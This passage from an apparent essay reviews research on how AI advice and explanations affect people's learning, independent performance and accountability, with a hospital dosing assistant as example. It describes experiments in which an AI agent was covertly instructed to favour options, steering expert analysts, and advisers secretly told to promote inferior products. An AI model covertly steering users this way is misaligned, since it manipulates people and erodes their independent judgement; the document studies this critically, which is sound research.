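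The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Participants read that it was usually but not always right, although it was always right. Every participant also answered questions about other facts without AI, under two conditions. In one, they learned only whether their answer was right, and in the other, they then also read the explanation that the Meal Assistant would have given.

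In the first experiment, the Meal Assistant gave a recommendation and an explanation before people answered. In the second, people answered first, then saw both and could change their answers. In the third, they saw the explanation alone and had to work out which meal it supported. The table gives the average normalised change between the first question and the third.

| What the AI gave | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
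|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Both, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions while they had it. The normalised change between the first question and the second was 0.341, 0.391 and 0.422 with the AI's help, and never more than 0.178 without it.

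People did not learn significantly more from a recommendation with an explanation than from being told whether they were right. The explanations were good enough to teach, since people learned significantly more from the same sentences when they read them after answering, as feedback. Making people commit to an answer first did not help, though Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to. They suggest that people may have just accepted or rejected the recommended answer, or that people study feedback on their own answer more closely than optional extra information from an AI.

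In the third experiment, people learned about as much from the explanation alone as from feedback with an explanation, and significantly more than from "right" or "wrong" alone. To use the sentence about avocados, they had to look for the avocado. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with new participants (the paper reports 300 in one place and 270 in another) and found all the same significant differences.

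No single experiment compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus a recommendation, so that comparison is between experiments with different participants. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, and most in the third were paid workers. But the replication used only volunteers, so this difference seems unlikely to explain the result.

People chose between only two meals, so the feedback "not quite" also revealed which answer was right. The group that learned least therefore had the same information that the AI's recommendation gave. Adding an explanation to that recommendation produced no detectable gain. The architecture experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had a similar result.

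Gajos and Mamykina list several limits. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments can't show what people would learn from one that does. The last test came within minutes, the decisions had no consequences, and the participants had no special expertise. The explanations were contrastive, covering only what favoured one meal over the other, and such explanations are harder to produce with many options. People who enjoy thinking hard also gained more from the explanations alone, scoring 0.388 against 0.255 for the rest.

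The final questions were also fairly easy by the standard set for the ward. Someone who remembered that avocados contain fat could answer the next question about avocados without knowing anything else about nutrition. The questions tested whether people remembered the reason and could apply it to another plate, which is less than Hills requires for understanding why. This makes it more striking that people who received advice with an explanation didn't do better on them.

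### What happens when the help stops

Several studies from 2026 tested people after AI help had ended, but most gave general help instead of a recommendation with a fixed rationale. The largest set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), includes three that recruited 1,222 people in total.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The model already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People who had had access to the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

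Part of that gap came from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment fixed this by using a short pre-test to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71% solved after AI help and 77% without it. This gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping wasn't. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% after AI help and 89% without it, and skipping was again more common among people who had used the AI.

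In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI reported that they had mainly asked it for answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The groups had done about equally well on the pre-test, but three easy fraction problems wouldn't reveal much about their ability.

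*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Bastani and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Among about 1,000 high-school students, access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. *Verification Learning Theory* adds that a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

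Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside experiments, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving things around on a graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. (This is less dramatic than it sounds. If students had been getting 70% right, a 25% fall in the odds would bring them down to about 64%.)

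In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85% instead. It's hard to think of a change in the curriculum or the students that would make them worse at word problems under supervision but better at home. AI use would explain both. But nobody observed the students using AI, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, compared with 3.2 million records for the study times, and its margin of error ranges from almost no fall to a fall of 44%.

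The logic puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause of the harm. Participants used five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle stage, some could give up a few points to see the correct position of one object, without an explanation. The final analysis included 124 people.

Participants without access to help improved most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while those whose help was easiest to get improved by 1.32. But this difference barely met a lenient standard of statistical significance, and all groups were about equally accurate in the final stage. The group with the easiest access to help was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92.

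After accounting for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found that the number of times people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. Spending a larger share of time working alone before asking modestly predicted greater improvement. This fits the idea that help does most harm when it replaces a person's own attempt. But people chose how long to try, so more determined people may have both tried longer and learned more.

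### Gains that carried over

In other experiments, people who had used an AI and then lost it did better than people who had never had it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read a report, work out what was going wrong at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and write to their boss with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

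Afterwards, everyone was tested without the assistant. They had to tell the boss, who hadn't read the email yet, what the root cause was, and then answer two multiple-choice questions. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among people with more education, those who had used it scored 0.071 higher, which could easily be chance.

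All of the gain came from the question about the root cause, which participants had just written about. Someone who had copied the diagnosis from the assistant could answer it from memory. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues avoid the word "learning" and call the effect "carry-over". On the ward, the equivalent would be asking the doctor to repeat why the last patient needed half the dose.

Even remembering the diagnosis took some effort. Among people who had asked the assistant for help with most of the task, those who spent more time than average on it did much better on the questions than those who spent less (0.732 versus 0.065 standard deviations above people who had used little help and little time). The two groups' emails were about equally good, so a manager who saw only the emails couldn't have told which writers knew what was in them.

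The strongest positive evidence comes from *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, because it tested people on new cases. People who had full AI help with the first 15 cases got 87.7% of later cases right without it, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had help. A third group got 82.4% after seeing only highlighted nodules and an estimate of how likely each was to be malignant, without the diagnostic features that the full help spelled out.

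So taking the AI away doesn't always reveal a loss. The kind of task may explain much of the difference. When the AI labels a nodule as probably malignant, the learner gets an example that helps them judge the next nodule. People in the architecture experiment could learn from labelled buildings in the same way. But knowing that the answer to one fraction problem is 7/12 doesn't help a person solve the next one, and the people who solved the problem alone got useful practice. Dosing by clearance is more like the fractions. A trainee who sees twenty correct doses may learn roughly what range is usual, but will still have to do the arithmetic for a new drug.

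### Which of these studies tested rationales?

Most of this evidence concerns AI help in general, so a fall in unaided performance does not always mean that explanations failed.

| Study | What the AI provided | Test without the AI | Did it test rationales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | A recommendation with an explanation, or an explanation alone | New meals, same facts | Yes |
| *Tool and Trainer?* | Labels on cases, with or without diagnostic features | New cases | Partly, since the two kinds of help differed in the features they gave |
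| Liu and colleagues | Any answer, hint or explanation people asked for | New problems | No |
| Wu and colleagues | The position of one object | New puzzles | No, the help included no reasons |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Whatever chatbots students used on their own | Supervised placement tests | No, it inferred AI use from study times and test results |
| Cruces and colleagues | Any help people asked for with a report and an email | Questions on the same case | No |

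To find out what the assistant's rationales add, the hospital needs to compare trainees who see its recommendations with rationales to trainees who see the same recommendations without them. A third group, with no assistant, would show whether trainees in either group learn more than they would from practice alone. If the first two groups do equally well on new cases without the assistant, the rationales added nothing to what trainees learned from the recommendations, even if the trainees liked reading them.

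Such a comparison takes more trainees than most wards have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct, the hospital needs roughly 350 answers from each group, or at least 70 trainees per group at five cases each. Several hospitals might have to run it together. A handful of well-chosen cases may be enough, though, to decide whether one particular trainee is ready to prescribe alone.

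The timing of the test also has to match what the trainee will face. The experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, by Liu and by Cruces all tested people almost as soon as the AI was gone, when they would best remember what it had said and any frustration at losing its help would be strongest. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes testing people months later, on topics they haven't practised. A trainee who will move next spring to a hospital without the assistant could take one test at the end of the placement and another, on different drugs, a few months after the move.

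## Find out whether the reasons people give are their own

Most organisations just ask the person who made the decision to justify it, rather than run a test like that. A consultant asks a junior doctor why the dose is low, and accepts a sensible answer. But a doctor who has just read the assistant's rationale can give a sensible answer even if that reasoning played no part in the decision. A recent experiment suggests that this can be true of experts too.

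### Fifty analysts and a coin

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what caused what. Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers in such work, while the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

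The participants were well qualified. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), says that 65% had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, and that all of them had passed a test of causal inference. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4% and to drop it otherwise, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. So the analysts had four choices to make:

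- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed (a method called difference-in-differences), or to compare the farms directly and adjust for their other differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

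Both options were defensible each time, and each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it from one side of the board's threshold to the other. The fifth decision was the recommendation itself.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and the participants didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), published on the German site KIberblick, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged, and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. Nobody received wrong advice in the ordinary sense, so counting switches to wrong answers would not have revealed a problem.

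On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, 72 of every 100 decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's suggestion by chance (72 + 14 = 86).

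Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates in a public analysis plan.

| What the agent's leaning might change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The policy recommended | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken in an analytical decision | +53 points | below 0.001 |

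The two middle results weren't statistically significant. There were only 50 recommendations to compare, and a simple comparison of 25 people with 25 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly 40 points or more. So we can't tell from the trial whether the agent could talk people into a policy directly, or into one that their own figures didn't support. KIberblick also points out that the researchers registered the plan after the first 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but late registration could hardly have produced an effect of 72 points.

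The agent probably influenced the recommendations in another way. In an analysis outside the registered plan, its leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If a board member asked an analyst why the cooperative should extend the service, the analyst might answer that it raised productivity by 6%, well above the threshold. That is a good reason, and the analyst may sincerely believe it. But the coin had its effect earlier, when the analyst was deciding what to count as productivity.

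Having their own view gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. According to 新智元, 60% of analysts who had taken a side changed it when the agent disagreed, which implies that about 7% did so when the agent agreed.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

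Some of that repetition is unavoidable, because there are only so many arguments for measuring yield per hectare. Taking an adviser's suggestion is also reasonable when either option would do. The complexity researcher Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence on matters they care less about. But an analyst who took the agent's suggestion for this reason could have said that both options were defensible and that the agent preferred this one. Hardly anyone can have said that, because so few mentioned the agent. Most argued for the option they had chosen, and presumably they would have argued just as competently for the other one if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who heard only the justification couldn't have told whether it was the reason for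 the choice.

The analysts may still have done better with the agent than they would have without it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, apparently by choice, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives organisations a good reason to keep the agent, even if they worry about who is making the judgement calls.

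IT之家 also reports that neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Fifty people are too few to settle that, and expertise did seem to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). There, 20 professionals thought aloud while working through the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. The two findings may well be compatible, because a data scientist can recognise an invalid solution but has no error to find when both options are valid.

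People don't necessarily notice an adviser's bias even when it harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it by about five to eight times, yet 76% to 87% of the people who used them called them helpful.

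People have this problem too. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking price of a house. The price shifted estate agents' valuations about as much as students', but the agents largely denied that it had affected them.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A doctor who can't explain a dose could admit it, and a pharmacist would learn a lot from the admission. AI advice seems to make such admissions rare. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also get an answer from a language model. The researchers had chosen details that this model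 nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the fourth and fifth, which reminded people of the payments at every question, people with AI declined 7–8% of the questions when money was at stake and 1–2% when it was not. Without AI, the figures were 39–41% and 32–35%, respectively. It made little difference whether people had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments on people's readiness to decline, but none of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it.

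With nothing at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

These experiments concern advice in general, since the model gave brief answers and nobody tested whether adding reasons mattered. They also used one kind of question and advice that was almost always wrong, and people may behave differently with a dependable adviser. A doctor who has already read the recommendation will probably have some answer to every question about it, so the best time for the hospital to find out what the doctor doesn't know is before the recommendation appears.

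### Students repeat their teachers too

The 77% is less alarming when compared with how people learn mathematics. Almost every student who can prove that the square root of 2 is irrational is repeating a proof more than two thousand years old. Suppose √2 were a fraction *a*/*b* in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a* is even. But then *b* must also be even, so the fraction wasn't in lowest terms. Examiners don't mark students down for having learned this argument from a teacher.

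An examiner who suspects that a student has only memorised the proof that √2 is irrational can ask for the same proof about √4, which is 2. A student who is reciting will conclude that √4 is irrational too, while one who understands the proof will see that it fails because *a*² = 4*b*² still makes *a* even but no longer forces *b* to be even.

We need to find out both where a reason came from and whether the person giving it understands it well enough to apply it, test it and say where it stops working. The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues provides strong evidence about where the analysts' reasons came from, but much less about how well the analysts understood them. Some analysts who repeated the agent's points may have understood them thoroughly, and a few may have known them for years.

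Understanding depends only on a person's command of a reason. Hills's abilities are all things a person can do with a reason, regardless of who thought of it. A doctor who recently learned about clearance from the assistant, and can now work out doses for unfamiliar drugs, understands it as well as one who learned it at medical school.

Accountability requires both command of the reason and an accurate record of where it came from. The doctor needs command to answer objections to the prescription. The hospital needs the record so that, if the reason turns out to be false, it can tell whether one doctor made a mistake or the assistant has been giving the same false reason to everyone on the ward. The trial suggests that people's own accounts will rarely mention the assistant, so the hospital should keep a log of what the assistant displayed.

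Checking is different, because a second person's agreement is worth most when it rests on something the AI didn't use. Two doctors may fully grasp the assistant's reason, but if they read it on the same screen and looked at nothing else, the second doctor's agreement adds little to the first's.

By a rough estimate from the trial's figures, two analysts who each independently follow their agent's leaning 86% of the time will make the same choice about 76% of the time if both agents lean the same way (0.86² + 0.14²), but only 24% of the time if the agents lean in opposite directions. A manager who saw two analysts agree might take this as a sign that the choice was sound, when the agreement came from the preference of the model they both used. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus among teams that use the same model.

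### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlapping evidence can mislead even a doctor who thinks independently. Suppose a kidney test puts the odds that half the dose is right at 4 to 1, or 80%, and the assistant then recommends half the dose. If the assistant had independent and equally strong evidence, the doctor could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it used the same test, the probability is still 80%, and a doctor who treats its agreement as a second opinion becomes much more confident without any new evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

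In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model how a person combines an AI's judgment with their own. The person and the AI each see some of the available clues and combine them into a score for or against an answer. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap and trusts the AI fully adds the two scores, which counts every shared clue twice.

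For instance, suppose a doctor weighs nine equally informative findings and is right 84% of the time, and the assistant relies on only three of them. The paper's formula implies that a doctor who treats the assistant's advice as new evidence will be right just under 83% of the time. If the assistant relied on only one of the nine, the figure would be just over 83%, so the better-informed assistant does slightly more harm. These losses are small because the findings the doctor counts twice are still good evidence, so the false confidence may well matter more than the lost accuracy.

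*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a similar result for numerical estimates. Someone who neglects the overlap expects an average squared error of 1/*T*, where *T* is the total precision of everything they think they know. The true figure is

1/*T* + 2λτ/*T*²

where τ is the precision of the AI's evidence. With *T* = 10, τ = 4 and half the AI's evidence shared, the error is 0.14, although the person expects 0.10. With no overlap, the extra term disappears.

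The MIT paper by Kong and colleagues works out the danger of double-counting in detail, but offers little evidence that people do it with AI. The paper applies its model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. Assistance raised their accuracy by 21 points, and they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap between the AI's information and their own was too small to show clearly whether they were allowing for it. In the paper's model, giving the AI too little weight can even protect people who double-count.

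The remedy takes little effort in any case. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who makes a mistaken diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as proof that it's right. In this example, the software could prompt the radiologist to look for other sources of information. A pharmacist who reviews the assistant's doses should likewise see the patient's results before the assistant's reasons, and should check at least one thing that the assistant didn't use.

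### How to question someone about a decision

A better interview looks for what the person can do with a reason and keeps a separate record of where the reason came from.

1. **Record the person's view before the advice appears.** One line is enough, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer. If the final decision differs, the interviewer can ask what changed the person's mind, and compare the answer with what the assistant had displayed.
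2. **Ask for the best case against the recommendation.** The rationale usually argues for one side, so the person is less likely to have this case ready. A vague remark that the AI might be wrong doesn't count, because it would fit any recommendation.
3. **Ask what would change the conclusion.** The data scientist Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets himself a similar standard. Before he puts his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.
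4. **Look for considerations that the AI didn't supply.** The interviewer checks the person's answers against the log. A new consideration has to be true and relevant, since anyone can pad an answer. Its absence isn't a failure if the rationale already covered everything that mattered.
5. **Vary the AI's leaning across people.** On practice cases with two acceptable answers, a coin decides which one the assistant argues for. If 80% choose an option when the assistant favours it and 30% choose it when the assistant favours the other, the coin is settling about half the decisions.

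Choosing the assistant's side by coin flip can show how much it influences doctors as a group, but a single case can't show whether one doctor followed the assistant or agreed with it anyway. The hospital should tell staff beforehand that the assistant may take sides in practice cases, and tell them afterwards which side it took.

### Two trainees explain the same dose

A patient normally takes 200 mg of a drug every 12 hours. The kidneys remove nearly all of it, and they are now working at half strength. Two ordinary ways to halve the daily total are to give 100 mg every 12 hours or 200 mg every 24 hours. The assistant recommends 100 mg every 12 hours because smaller doses keep the level steadier. Two trainees, Tom and Maya, accept this. When the pharmacist asks them why, they both say the kidneys are clearing the drug slowly and smaller doses keep the level steadier.

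The pharmacist asks each of them for the strongest argument for 200 mg once a day. Tom says that the kidney test might be wrong, which is an argument against reducing the dose at all. When pressed, he says that once a day would leave the patient with too little of the drug. This is wrong because both schedules give 200 mg a day and therefore the same average level.

Maya starts from the fact that both schedules give the same total dose, then calculates how much of the drug each would keep in the body. Half of this drug leaves the body every 6 hours when the kidneys are healthy, but now that takes 12 hours. Ignoring the time the tablets take to dissolve, she finds that 100 mg every 12 hours will keep the amount in the body between 100 and 200 mg once it has settled. Giving 200 mg once a day will let it vary between about 67 and 267 mg, the same range as in a healthy patient on the usual dose.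 She says the assistant is right that smaller doses keep the amount steadier, but she would choose once a day for a drug that depends on high peaks, as some antibiotics do.

When asked what else would change her mind, Maya says she would reconsider if a new blood test showed that the patient's kidneys had recovered. She adds that his wife says he often forgets his evening tablets, which is another reason to dose once a day. Tom says he would change the dose if the assistant did.

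Maya and Tom both took their first answers from the screen, and a consultant who stopped there would have passed them both. Maya's later answers show that she understands the reason. The wife's remark also gives her information the assistant never had, which she can use to check the recommendation. But the interview can't show that Maya had thought of any of this when she accepted the dose, because the pharmacist's questions may have prompted it. The pharmacist can only find that out from the line Maya wrote before the assistant's advice appeared.

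## Choose what the AI shows and when

Writing that line first may also have changed how Maya read the assistant's advice. A designer or manager can choose among several such arrangements, which change what the doctor sees or in what order. Nearly all of them take time, reduce goodwill or lead people to stop following some good advice.

### Answer first, wait, or ask for the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement to make the person think before going on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

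*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tests three ways of delaying an AI's advice. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

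When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The right ingredient was found 8% of the time by the first group and 27% by the second. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

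Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals (57% against 56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Forcing is worthwhile if following bad advice is more dangerous than ignoring good advice.

In this experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64, but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system weren't significant. Even so, later papers often describe forcing as unpopular. The added time is a more certain drawback, since a 30-second wait on each of 40 prescriptions adds 20 minutes to a shift.

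The benefit doesn't appear everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Answering first can also lead people to rely on the AI too little. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays first used the AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. Answering first also doesn't seem to teach people much by itself, as Gajos and Mamykina found in their study of meals.

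A ward can spot these failures in its records. If doctors enter the usual dose every time and then switch to whatever the assistant recommends, the first answer has become a formality. If they hardly ever switch, even when the advice is correct, they have become too attached to their first answer. A button fails in similar ways if people press it as soon as a case opens or never press it.

### Hold back the recommendation

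An assistant could instead show its reasons and leave the doctor to work out the dose. This helped people learn in the meal experiments, but there they could get from the reason to the answer in one step.

Le and colleagues tested a harder case, asking 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price from six facts such as age, location and quality of construction. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

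The AI measured each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it was under one hypothesis with how likely it was under the others:

weight = log [P(finding | hypothesis) ÷ P(finding | other hypotheses)]

Suppose a patient is drowsy and the doctor suspects that a drug has built up. If 60% of drowsy patients with a build-up have a poor kidney result, compared with 20% of those without, the result is three times as likely under the doctor's hypothesis as otherwise. Its weight is log 3, which is positive, so it counts in favour of the hypothesis. A finding that was less likely under the hypothesis than otherwise would have a negative weight and count against it.

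| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The error score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what was true. Evidence alone made people more independent of the AI but no more accurate. Comments from another 95 people suggest that those who saw the evidence alone often ignored it because they couldn't tell which price it supported, and used the facts about the house instead.

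So a doctor needs a reason that connects to the decision. "The kidneys remove nearly all of this drug and are working at half strength" is enough for a doctor who can do the arithmetic, but an unlabelled bar chart is not. A reason can also give away most of the recommendation, as "this patient needs a smaller dose because the kidneys are slow" does. Withholding the recommendation is failing if doctors give the same answers they would have given with no assistant, or if they take much longer and start ringing the pharmacist for the dose.

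### Show evidence for and against

The third group in the house experiment had a version of what Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual arrangement "recommend and defend". Miller instead proposes that the system help people rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The person then chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The doctor with the drowsy patient could ask about a drug build-up, then about an infection, and decide between them.

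In the house experiment, showing people all the evidence gave the best error score and took no extra time. However, the AI was wrong about half of the twelve houses. Compared with people who saw its prediction, people who saw all the evidence agreed with the AI 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong, but also 6.6 points less often when it was right. Suppose people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, and every wrong prediction they avoided led them to the right price. Those who saw the evidence would still make fewer correct choices than those who saw the prediction if the AI was right more than about 76% of the time, as many assistants are.

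Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He showed 375 people in Germany 20 characteristics, such as age and education, of each of four individuals and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. People in the evaluative group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Their average error score was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. These differences weren't significant, but the evaluative group was significantly slower, at 52 seconds per case compared with 41 in each of the other two groups.

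Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, and most people who clicked both buttons did so within a few seconds. When Kornowicz asked people how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. The lists of evidence may have replaced some of people's own thinking about the case.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence all the time, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons. Kornowicz's AI was only slightly better than his unaided participants, so they had little to gain from using it. Both experiments tested lay people, although Miller had in mind important decisions that come up rarely. Neither experiment tested what people could do afterwards without the AI.

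The evidence an AI shows can also point to the wrong answer. For one house, everything on the screen suggested a medium price, and all the participants who saw it and explained their choices picked medium, but the right answer was high. In clinical work, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that a citation on the screen can replace the checking it was meant to encourage, although its estimates of the harm are imprecise and observational. A hospital can check for this with practice cases in which the displayed evidence is lopsided and the patient's chart contradicts it.

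### Put the reason as a question

The assistant could ask the doctor, "The kidneys are working at half strength. How much of this drug do they remove?" instead of stating that the dose should be halved because the kidneys are slow. The doctor then has to supply the missing step.

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested questions like this with 210 people who judged whether statements were logically valid. People who read the AI's explanation as a question were better at recognising flawed statements than people who read an ordinary explanation or got no feedback. They also had a stronger desire to check the information against other sources. Part of this effect could come from questions simply making people suspicious, so a hospital that adopts the idea should also check that its doctors don't start rejecting sound advice.

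The choice of question also matters. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Some people had to answer questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. Questions about what the plan assumed reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Questions about what would happen if a step changed did less, and asking both kinds didn't help further. Yet in interviews, people found the "what if" questions more helpful, so choosing questions by user satisfaction would have favored the less effective kind.

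Designers can find ideas in *Questions* (2025), which sorts Socratic questions into types for building a "reflection machine". Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, recommends the technique but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. Questions take time to answer, and that time is wasted once doctors paste the same sentence into every box, so someone has to read at least a sample of the answers.

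### Explain why the likely human answer is wrong

Suppose a patient's kidneys work at half strength, but the kidneys normally remove only a fifth of the drug, so the assistant recommends 90% of the usual dose. A doctor who expected to halve the dose may accept this without seeing why halving it would be wrong. A contrastive explanation addresses the answer the doctor expected, for example, "Many doctors would halve this dose because the kidneys are at half strength, but the liver removes most of this drug."

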